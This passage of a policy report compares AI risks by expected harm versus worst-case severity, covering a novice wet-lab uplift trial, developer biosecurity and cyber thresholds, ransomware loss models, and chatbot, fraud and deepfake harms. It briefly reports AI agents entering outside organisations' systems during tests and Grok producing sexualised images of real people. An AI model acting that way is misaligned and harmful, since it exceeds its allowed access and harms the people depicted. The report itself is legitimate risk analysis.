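Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their most capable models proprietary and protect them against users who try to get round the restrictions, and the law would require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Experts thought that together these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase, or 0.85 percentage points. Since every epidemic in the question kills at least 100,000 people, this reduction would lower expected deaths by at least 850 a year. If the average toll were 2.5 million, it would lower them by about 21,000 a year.

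Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' forecasts implied that the risk then rose to 1.5 per cent. Yet when the same institute later surveyed 77 forecasters, including biosecurity experts and virologists, their median estimate on a similar question about 2028 was still 0.3 per cent. The two groups were different, so this does not prove that anyone was inconsistent, but it suggests that people attach less importance to a test result once it has happened than they expected to beforehand.

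The survey and Righetti's model are not independent estimates, because he used the survey as one of his sources and the institute recommended the superforecasters who reviewed his work. Both estimates put the yearly risk far below the one-in-three chance of a major biological attack within ten years that Lugar's specialists gave in 2005.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large test of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the study randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, to two groups. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without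 instruction on five tasks that resemble stages in making a virus.

Three of those tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* by Active Site, the non-profit organisation that ran the trial, explains that one or two lucky participants could have changed which group came out ahead.

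The trial was too small for such a rare outcome. The team had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates it found, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting that AI had doubled the odds of success. The team also pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis it designed afterwards. This suggested that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have been anything from a slight hindrance to a considerable help. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked, so some benefit is more likely than none.

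Righetti's model can convert these results into expected deaths. If AI makes everyone except the PhD biologists 1.4 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, and nobody becomes more willing to attack, the risk rises by about a tenth, or roughly 200 deaths a year on a baseline of 2,000. If the multiplier is 2.62, the top of the interval, the risk rises by about two-fifths, or 800 deaths a year. Both increases are small because most of the baseline risk comes from trained biologists, whom the trial did not study.

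Righetti's first test required AI to raise the success rate by 10 percentage points, but in the trial the rate was 1.4 points lower with AI. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the trial's counts, runs from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher. Mid-2025 models therefore probably fell short of that threshold for beginners, though the trial's tasks differed from his. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, and no participant had to carry out the whole process.

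### What the trial says about newer models

Nobody appears to have published a replication with 2026 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst-case risk from the most advanced systems. How far the result applies to those systems depends on why AI helped so little in the study.

Perhaps the beginners did not know how to use the AI. Two-fifths of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups found YouTube more useful than any single model. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) describes a similar gap on written questions about virology experiments. Experts averaged 22 per cent, beginners with AI scored 28, and the latest models working alone scored 55 to 61. If users' lack of skill is the obstacle, practice and better software could help them get more from AI even without better models.

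The other possibility is that the models were not good enough. RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, later analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire. In that case, more accurate models would help more. Neither explanation is a reason to treat the small effect of 2025 as permanent, but the effect may not have grown, since beginners might still lack the manual skill to follow good advice.

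The forecasters had expected higher success rates. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 12 per cent success without AI and 27 per cent with it. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 per cent. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate of that risk fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

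If a future trial found 25 per cent success with AI and 5 per cent without, the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7 per cent. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would thus roughly double the risk, because the other stages of an attack would remain as hard as before. The forecasters expected only 7 per cent success with AI if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. They may be too cautious, as forecasters were about the virology test.

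### Developers' thresholds

AI companies use their own tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added safeguards against weapons development because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI and Google took similar precautions that year for the same reason. None of the three companies had shown that its models gave people this help.

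Anthropic now uses two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for new ones. In June 2026 it treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and said that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The following month it reached the same conclusions about both thresholds for Claude Opus 5.

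MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for a later model, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic also placed below CB-2. CB-2 concerns whether AI could replace the highly specialised experts a well-funded team would need. MCNAIR noted that the assessment depends heavily on tests that need a lot of human work, and the newest automated test it could find for this threshold dated from May.

These findings cannot be used directly in an expected-harm ranking. A company that treats a model as having reached CB-1 is taking a precaution, and that decision doesn't measure how many more people could succeed. CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams, which Righetti's model leaves out. But his third scenario suggests that CB-2 deserves close attention, because adding the discovery of new viruses raised his estimate by 38,000 deaths a year, compared with 12,000 for the two earlier abilities combined. Anthropic is also least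 certain about new weapons.

### Pandemics first, or evidence first

*Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) argues that evaluators should start with pandemic-scale harms, mainly because there may be little chance to stop such an event once it has begun. It also argues that testing whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning" is too vague, and too narrow because it leaves out laboratory accidents, which could also start a pandemic. Concentrating on a few extreme capabilities would leave most biological research unaffected.

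Their rule resembles the compromise that sets a minimum severity and then considers likelihood. It is reasonable within biology, where an evaluator has to choose among many capabilities, but it does not show that biology should come before cyberattacks or fraud. Showing that would require comparing expected harm or deciding to give large disasters extra weight.

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues doubt that the evidence justified the attention biological risk from AI was receiving. They found three studies that compared AI with the internet for help in planning an attack. Two found no statistically significant benefit from AI, and the third, by Anthropic, reported a minor one without enough detail to judge it. Even a clear benefit in planning would apply only to an early stage of an attack, since an attacker also needs skills, equipment and materials.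 Peppin and colleagues want researchers to analyse the whole chain from intention to harm and to pay more attention to specialised biological models.

Pannu and colleagues had already answered part of this. In one of those studies, experts with AI scored higher on all five measures of accuracy, but none of the differences was statistically significant. A small study can easily miss a real effect, as the 2025 trial also shows. Pannu and colleagues add that automated laboratories may weaken the practical barriers that sceptics rely on.

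Righetti's model is the kind of analysis that Peppin and colleagues asked for, and it partly supports both sides. The baseline risk is well below that of many public health problems, as Peppin and colleagues would expect, and the largest increases depend on AI abilities that the 2025 trial did not find. But once AI has those abilities, the expected harm is large even though most attackers would still fail.

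Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* (2026) makes a sceptical case like Mueller's on nuclear terrorism. If an attack requires seven steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is less than 1 per cent, so the odds stay low even if AI helps with a few of them. This is correct for any one attacker, but for expected harm the relative change in the odds matters more than their level. If AI made one of the seven steps certain, the chance of success would still be only 1.6 per cent, but that is twice the original chance, so expected deaths would also double.

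Much of the remaining disagreement is about how many people want to cause a pandemic. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who worries that many malicious people lack only the ability, and the researcher David Manheim, who says that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. In Righetti's model, raising science graduates' success in the laboratory to 10 per cent leaves the total below 10,000 deaths a year if nothing else changes, and raising their willingness alone to one in a million leaves it below 33,000. Doing both takes it above 100,000. Estimating willingness is a matter for intelligence services and people who study terrorism.

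Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* (2026) reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, partly for medical research. The total could reach about $400 million, which would be worth spending to prevent 40 deaths if each life is valued at $10 million. Those 40 deaths would be one in 300 of a single year's total if AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, as in Righetti's second scenario, or one in five if it adds 200, as the trial's central estimate implies.

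Another trial would be much cheaper. In a post for METR (2026), Righetti, a senior author of the first trial, puts that trial's cost at $1.9 million and recommends a new one every six months. He also wants trials with experts, though they would be harder to recruit and their success would be harder to define. At $10 million a life, a trial would justify its cost if it led to safeguards that reduced expected deaths by 0.2. Righetti thinks the main obstacle is finding people who can run these trials, since the first one took a team of four more than a year.

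## AI-assisted cyberattacks: frequent losses and a systemic worst case

Criminals break into computers every day, so analysts of cyberattacks, unlike analysts of biological attacks, don't have to guess whether anyone will try. They can work from police reports, insurance claims and estimates of yearly cost. They also study worst cases that have never happened, such as a week-long blackout across much of the United States. AI could increase both the ordinary losses and the chance of an extreme loss.

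### What cybercrime costs in a year

Victims reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2024, and the largest category was investment fraud rather than hacking. The centre's figure for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, was only about $12 million, because many victims report no amount and the centre leaves out lost business and repairs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of $813 million for ransoms paid worldwide in 2024.

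Estimates of the total global cost vary much more. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* surveys 27 of them. It counts money stolen or extorted, the cost of responding to attacks, and spending on defence, but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations because they are harder to measure. Including defence spending makes the harm a test could prevent look larger than it is, since companies would keep buying security software even if attacks fell by half.

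*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses three possible totals for yearly losses: $100 billion, $500 billion and $1 trillion. At $10 million a life, the middle figure is equivalent to 50,000 deaths a year.

With a total this large, a small percentage increase is a lot of money. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) examines how much AI would have to help criminals to add $1 billion or $10 billion of damage. On a total of $500 billion, those are increases of 0.2 and 2 per cent. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also compares the yearly harm from an AI model with a $1 billion benchmark taken from legislation. California's 2025 law on advanced AI uses the same sum, but for damage from a single incident. Thousands of small thefts could exceed $1 billion over a year, whereas very few single attacks have ever cost that much. The yearly test is therefore closer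 to expected harm, and the single-incident test is closer to worst-case severity.

### NotPetya, data breaches and insurers' scenarios

The most expensive known cyberattack is NotPetya, destructive software that Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine in 2017. It spread to companies around the world, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion. That is 2 per cent of the middle estimate of one year's cybercrime losses, or 10 per cent of the lowest. By comparison, the Black Death caused nearly two-fifths of all the deaths in Cirillo and Taleb's record of epidemics.

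Data breaches have a heavier tail. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, in *The extreme risk of personal data breaches and the erosion of privacy* (2016), studied breaches of more than 50,000 records and estimated a tail exponent of 0.37 for 2015, with an upper limit of about 200 million records. By the formula used earlier for epidemics, about a tenth of these breaches would exceed 10 million records, and that tenth would contain 85 per cent of the records exposed. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, in *Hype and heavy tails* (2016), found instead that a log-normal curve fits breach sizes well, and that breaches had become neither larger nor more frequent over a decade. Neither study measured financial losses, and a breach of 100 million records doesn't necessarily cost a hundred times as much as a breach of one million, so we can't calculate expected losses directly from these results.

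Insurers worry most about events that hit many of their customers at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers, and one estimate put the cost to the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. That was an accident, but an attacker could exploit the same kind of dependence on a shared supplier. CyberCube's *AI demands new approach to cyber underwriting* warns that AI may add to this dependence if many businesses come to rely on the same few model providers.

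In 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London published a scenario in which a cyberattack disrupts payment systems worldwide. The average loss across its three versions was $3.5 trillion over five years, and the most severe version reached $16 trillion. If the average version had a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year, a common standard for insurers' reserves, it would add $17.5 billion a year to expected losses. The annual chance would need to be about one in seven to match the $500 billion lost to ordinary cybercrime each year. On these figures, ordinary losses make up most of the expected harm, unlike in pandemics.

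### A ransomware model step by step

Murray and colleagues, a team led by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of attack, from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to espionage by governments. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains that they started with cyberattacks because AI is already increasing that risk and because it is easier to quantify than most. Each model multiplies four numbers:

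expected loss per year = groups of attackers × attempts per group × chance of success × cost of a successful attack

One model covers ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees. To estimate the number of attackers, the researchers started with about 700 criminal groups and individuals and kept only those with the right size, targets and methods, which left ten groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. Each group makes about 200 attempts a year. An attempt must succeed at every stage, and multiplying the chances for each stage gives a 6.4 per cent chance of overall success. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery, since only about 30 per cent of victims pay the ransom. The expected loss without AI is therefore $102 million a year.

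Nine cybersecurity specialists then estimated how each number would change if criminals had AI that could solve particular test problems. They compared their reasons in a workshop and estimated again. This took so much time that they covered only the ransomware model. For the other eight models, the team asked a language model to play five different experts. The team also had the language model repeat the specialists' work on ransomware, and published only the language model's ransomware estimates in detail. The table shows the product of the most likely values from those estimates.

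| | Without AI | Best AI of autumn 2025 | AI that solves the hardest test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Cost of a successful attack | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.95 million |
| Loss per year | $102 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |

These products don't show how uncertain the estimates are, so the team also ran 100,000 simulations, drawing each input from its range. For the AI of autumn 2025, 90 per cent of the results lie between $9 million and $1.7 billion. The most common result is only $103 million, because in many simulations one stage nearly always fails. But expected harm depends on the mean, which is about $450 million for a log-normal curve with that range. The human specialists estimated much larger increases than the language model did, in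 some cases more than ten times as large.

Expected losses rose with current AI in seven of the nine models. They fell for government espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the language model estimated that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. A less informative reason is that the language model's ranges were often narrower than those in the original estimates, which removed the most expensive possibilities and lowered the mean.

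Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. They used only two sets of test problems to link AI's abilities to real attacks. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an online discussion of the work, a team member calls this probably the main limitation. The team also assumed in its models that criminals can get past AI companies' safeguards and that defenders do not respond.

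Murray and colleagues think damage per attack probably has a heavy tail, but they did not model the tail separately. This is the most important gap for comparing risk domains. A 1 per cent yearly chance of another attack as costly as NotPetya would add $100 million to expected yearly losses, as much as the entire ransomware scenario without AI.

### Worms and blackouts

NotPetya was a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another by itself. For GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), a small group of experts estimated how the risk would change if AI that could help attackers develop data-damaging worms became widely available. Their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median expected damage from all worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. A rise from $10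 billion to $30 billion, for example, would add 4 per cent to the middle estimate of cybercrime losses. GovAI considers this enough reason for AI companies to test whether their models can help develop such worms, though the experts disagreed about which safeguards would help most.

According to GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (2026), an attack on the US power grid would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage. That is about ten thousand times the disruption caused by any cyberattack on a grid so far. The main obstacle for an attacker is coordinating enough people and skills against dozens or hundreds of targets, rather than any single technical problem. GovAI therefore considers the scenario a poor trigger for costly precautions.

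Others have put the damage from such a blackout much higher. In 2015 Lloyd's estimated that an attack cutting power to 93 million Americans would cost between $243 billion and $1 trillion. Under either estimate, a team that ranked risks by worst case would test for attacks on the grid before worms, even though worms have already caused billions of dollars of damage.

### Critical capability in 2026

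OpenAI first treated one of its models as having High cyber capability in February 2026. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the next level, Critical. It confirmed on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra had. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 5 November, OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical and released it only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA.

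OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their own AI agents had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and delayed parts of Astra's release while it strengthened its safeguards. By the autumn, cyberattacks were directly delaying OpenAI's work, regardless of where a formal ranking placed them.

The ransomware formula starts with the number of criminal groups, so it would count an attack that nobody ordered as zero. A team could include such an attack under cyberattacks or under loss of control, but counting the full damage under both would overstate the combined risk.

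A Critical rating describes what a model can do, but there is less evidence that losses have risen to match. *AI is reshaping cyber risk*, by the cyber insurer Resilience, reports that the most prominent AI attacks of early 2026 did not appear in the company's claims. Instead, AI was making familiar methods such as fraudulent emails more effective. The figures cover only one insurer's customers and predate Astra's release, so they are weak evidence of what Critical models will do.

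### Whether defenders gain as much

A model that can find software flaws for attackers can also find them for the companies that have to fix them. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore tells AI developers to weigh the benefits to defenders as well as the risks. CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and that Firefox's maker has begun to fix them. The researchers also reported 304 critical findings in Linux, an operating system that many servers use, and proposed repairs.

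Suppose AI leads criminals to make 50 per cent more attempts but also helps defenders cut the success rate by a third. The number of successful attacks stays the same (1.5 × 2/3 = 1), and so does the expected loss if each successful attack costs as much as before. An evaluator who measured only the help to criminals would report a 50 per cent increase.

Whether the two effects balance depends partly on how fast people install patches. Murray and colleagues cite British findings that criminals can often exploit a flaw within a week of a patch's release, while a tenth of devices may still be unpatched four months later. People are also harder to protect than software. At a 2025 meeting described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), one participant expected AI to help defenders close flaws too fast for attackers to keep up, but thought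 society was much weaker against deception.

The benefits may be uneven too. *Who Pays?*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that small and foreign companies may suffer the heaviest losses because they have fewer resources for security. Better defences at large companies could even push criminals towards these weaker targets, much as a vaccine against one biological agent could lead a terrorist to choose another.

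### Comparing deaths with dollars

Cyberattacks have killed few people so far. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 older or disabled patients from 2016 to 2021, or about ten a year. At $10 million a life, those deaths add about $100 million a year to the cost of cybercrime, which hardly changes the total. A cyberattack that caused a long blackout could kill many more. Texas officials attributed 246 deaths to the winter storm of February 2021, when more than 4.5 million homes lost power. If deaths rose in proportion, a week without power for 100 million people in similar cold might kill several thousand.

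Biological attacks rank first by worst-case severity because a deliberately started pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people, while cyberattacks rank first by the harm they already cause each year. An AI evaluator has more reason to compare how much harm AI would add to each, and that ranking depends on how much value is placed on a life.

Suppose AI increases cybercrime losses by 10 per cent, or $50 billion a year on the middle estimate of $500 billion. Righetti estimated that AI able to pass his two biological tests would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. If a life is valued at $10 million, those deaths equal a loss of $120 billion a year, and biological attacks rank above cyberattacks. The order reverses if a life is valued below about $4.2 million ($50 billion ÷ 12,000). The values implied by the British risk register range from £1 million a death at the bottom of its scale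 to about £10 million near the top, so they could support either order.

The ranking depends even more on how much harm AI adds, which is uncertain. If AI adds only 200 deaths a year from biological attacks, as the central estimate from the 2025 laboratory trial implies, cyberattacks rank first as long as a life is valued at less than $250 million. If AI adds 12,000 deaths but defenders' gains hold the increase in cybercrime to 1 per cent, biological attacks rank first as long as a life is valued at more than about $420,000.

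## Manipulation and chatbot harms: does a severity test crowd out likelier risks?

Until April 2025, OpenAI's safety policy covered persuasion, the use of AI to change what people believe or do, alongside cyberattacks and weapons. The company then adopted a test based mainly on severity and dropped persuasion because it did not meet it. Critics of such tests warn that a focus on extreme harms can crowd out more likely ones by taking attention, money or testing away from them. Many of these more likely harms involve chatbots and image generators that people use every day.

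### How OpenAI graded persuasion

OpenAI (2023) listed persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. The other three categories were cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The company was worried about cost. Strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort, such as talking to voters one at a time, whereas a model could produce equally persuasive material for almost nothing. It set four levels:

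| Level | How persuasive the model's output is |
|---|---|
| Low | About as persuasive as a low-quality article |
| Medium | About as persuasive as typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece |
| High | As persuasive as a person who can change a whole country's mind |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests |

OpenAI's rules allowed it to release a model only if the model scored medium risk or below with safeguards in place. In 2024 it rated its o1 model medium risk for persuasion, so a model rated one level higher would have needed stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI described its risk categories as the smallest set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. This is possibilistic thinking, which focuses on what could happen rather than what is likely.

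### Five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. OpenAI did not publish how it assessed persuasion against each one, so the last column below is only a plausible reading.

| Criterion | What it requires | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from the capability to severe harm | Yes, for example through an election |
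| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | Doubtful, since a persuasive essay may not change a vote |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or a comparable loss | Disputed, because an election has no agreed price |
| Net new | Impossible at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Arguable, because AI makes persuasion so cheap |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or cannot feasibly remedy | Disputed |

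OpenAI defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It says it chose this high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. None of the criteria measures how probable the harm is, because a risk counts as plausible as long as someone can describe how it would happen.

However, the company does not rank risks by worst-case severity alone. Few misuses of AI could be worse than those involving nuclear weapons, but it moved them to a lower tier for further research because physical barriers are high and nobody can fully study the subject outside classified settings. It uses severity more directly within a category, testing for biological weapons ahead of chemical ones because biological weapons could do more damage.

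OpenAI said it removed persuasion because many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level" and because the risks do not fit the criteria, but it did not name the criterion they fail. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what replaced the tests: the Model Spec (the company's published rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

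*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes critics who raised different objections. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, said OpenAI had ignored context and that persuasion can be extremely dangerous to children or to people living under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects manipulated media, thought it was a mistake to downgrade deception while models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies would drop risks from their policies just as their systems came close to posing them.

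The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes the most detailed case in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He concludes that only the last criterion could explain the removal, and he thinks OpenAI misapplied it. A harm that is reversible in principle may be irreversible in practice if the people it affects have been persuaded not to reverse it. He would have kept persuasion at least as a subject for research. His argument is strongest for a model that can convince almost anyone of almost anything, and nobody has shown that such a model is possible. But that uncertainty is also a reason to keep measuring, because otherwise OpenAI may not notice how close it is to building one.

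A safety researcher who defended the decision anonymously to Goldman and Kahn said that persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Goldman and Kahn point to research in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories, so a high score for persuasion does not by itself indicate harm. This is a better reason to test differently than to have no test. Evaluators could measure whether a model deceives people or exploits their distress, rather than only whether it changes their minds.

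### Manipulation returns under European rules

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. In 2026 OpenAI put manipulation back on a public list of risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy the code and a Californian law. The document covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated attempts to distort people's behaviour.

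The return was only partial. For cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, OpenAI estimates probability as well as severity and sorts models into three tiers. For manipulation it has no tiers, calls its approach "exploratory" and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on testing before it. The 2023 rules defined a level of manipulative ability at which OpenAI would have to hold a model back, but the current ones do not.

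The numerical threshold also changed. The new document includes any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. Those numbers are far lower than the thousands of deaths and hundreds of billions of dollars in the Preparedness Framework, but the single-incident requirement excludes harms that build up one person at a time. The Preparedness Framework also remains in place, and OpenAI called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when it announced the new document.

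OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting that framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that it was doing so because models were reaching thresholds the company had only imagined when it wrote most of the text in 2023. OpenAI still judged its Astra model under the existing version on 1 September, and it does not appear to have published the new one by late November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes other changes, including safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public. These changes deal mainly with models that escape or work against their instructions.

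OpenAI moved part of its work on persuasion to the Model Spec, which it later revised. In the October 2026 version, OpenAI made human agency one of five core values and instructed models to help users reach their own decisions, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI admitted that its current models do not yet fully follow the revised spec.

### People in crisis

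In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. About 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so those shares come to about 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that the figures could change as its methods improve, because such conversations are rare and hard to detect.

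These are counts of people who used a chatbot during a crisis, not of people it harmed. Many would have been in crisis anyway, and some may have got help sooner because the chatbot directed them to a hotline. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same person may appear in many weeks.

The World Health Organization estimated that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or about 9.2 in every 100,000. At that rate, about 74,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar calculation in a 2025 interview and arrived at 1,500 a week.

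A ranking should depend on how much the chatbot changes that number. If it raised its users' suicide rate by 1 per cent, it would cause about 740 more deaths a year, and a 1 per cent reduction would prevent as many. Nobody has measured the effect well enough to know its direction, let alone its size, and a 1 per cent change would be very hard to see in national statistics.

Lawsuits are another source of evidence. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI over his suicide, and seven more lawsuits followed in November, four of them over suicides. OpenAI denied responsibility for the teenager's death. Unlike population figures, the lawsuits describe what the chatbot told particular people. But they don't show that those who died would otherwise have lived, and the families who sue don't represent everyone affected.

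A company can at least measure how its model replies. OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians on how ChatGPT should respond, then tested the updated model on more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm. By OpenAI's own automated grading, the model behaved as intended in 91 per cent of them, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty, so the remaining 9 per cent does not measure how often ChatGPT harms users. But the gain shows that a developer can reduce some of these failures within months.

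### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

American consumers reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission. Nobody knows how much of this involved AI, since victims often cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote to them. In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte projected that generative AI could help push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. The FBI's total for 2024, $16.6 billion, is close to what that projection implies, but fraud was rising quickly before generative AI tools existed. The FBI's total also includes crimes that belong under cyberattacks, so a team that ranks fraud separately has to avoid counting those losses twice.

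In one of the largest known deepfake frauds, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million in 2024 after joining a video call with fake colleagues. Forty thefts of that size would total about $1 billion.

Sexual deepfakes of real people are better documented, but it is harder to put a monetary value on their harm. Umbach and colleagues reported in 2024 that 2.2 per cent of more than 16,000 people surveyed in ten countries said they had been victims. Thorn, a child protection organisation, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, and 6 per cent said that someone had made deepfake nudes of them. Both figures cover a person's whole life so far rather than one year, and they leave out people who never discovered the images.

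The number of images can grow very quickly. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 3,440 AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, began asking it to undress people in photographs. From a sample of 20,000 images, the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days.

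Some counts of AI harms are misleading. The American clearing house for reports of child abuse material received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon filed most of the 2025 reports after finding known abuse images in data it had gathered to train models. That discovery is serious, but the increase in reports doesn't show that people generated seven times as many images.

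### What a threshold for single events leaves out

These figures allow only a rough estimate of yearly harm. Suppose that chatbots raise their users' suicide rate by 1 per cent, that AI accounts for a tenth of the fraud Americans report, and that a million people a year become victims of sexual deepfakes, each suffering harm valued at $5,000. All three assumptions are guesses, and chatbots might even lower the suicide rate.

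| Harm | Yearly total | Yearly total in money | Typical or largest single event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 740 deaths | $7.4 billion | one death |
| Fraud | $1.25 billion | $1.25 billion | about $25 million |
| Sexual deepfakes | 1 million victims | $5 billion | $5,000 per victim |

Each total is above $1 billion a year, but no single event comes near 50 deaths or $1 billion. A team that counted only events above those thresholds would record zero harm in all three rows. If it also considered an attack with a 1 per cent yearly chance of killing 5,000 people, it would record 50 expected deaths a year. The attack would rank first even though it has about a fifteenth as many expected deaths as the suicides.

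The same threshold excludes little of the expected harm in a domain with a heavy tail. Righetti counted only epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people, so a minimum of 50 deaths, or even several thousand, would not change his estimate for biological attacks. The threshold is therefore a reasonable shortcut to expected harm for pandemics but a very poor one for fraud. Applying it to both makes pandemics look worse relative to fraud than either their probability or their damage justifies.

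A threshold that counts only deaths and financial losses would also miss most of the damage from the Grok deepfakes, because humiliation and fear are neither. This would be true even if the episode counted as one incident, which someone could argue because it followed from one company's decisions about one product. A ranking by expected harm would miss the same damage if the team measured only deaths and financial losses.

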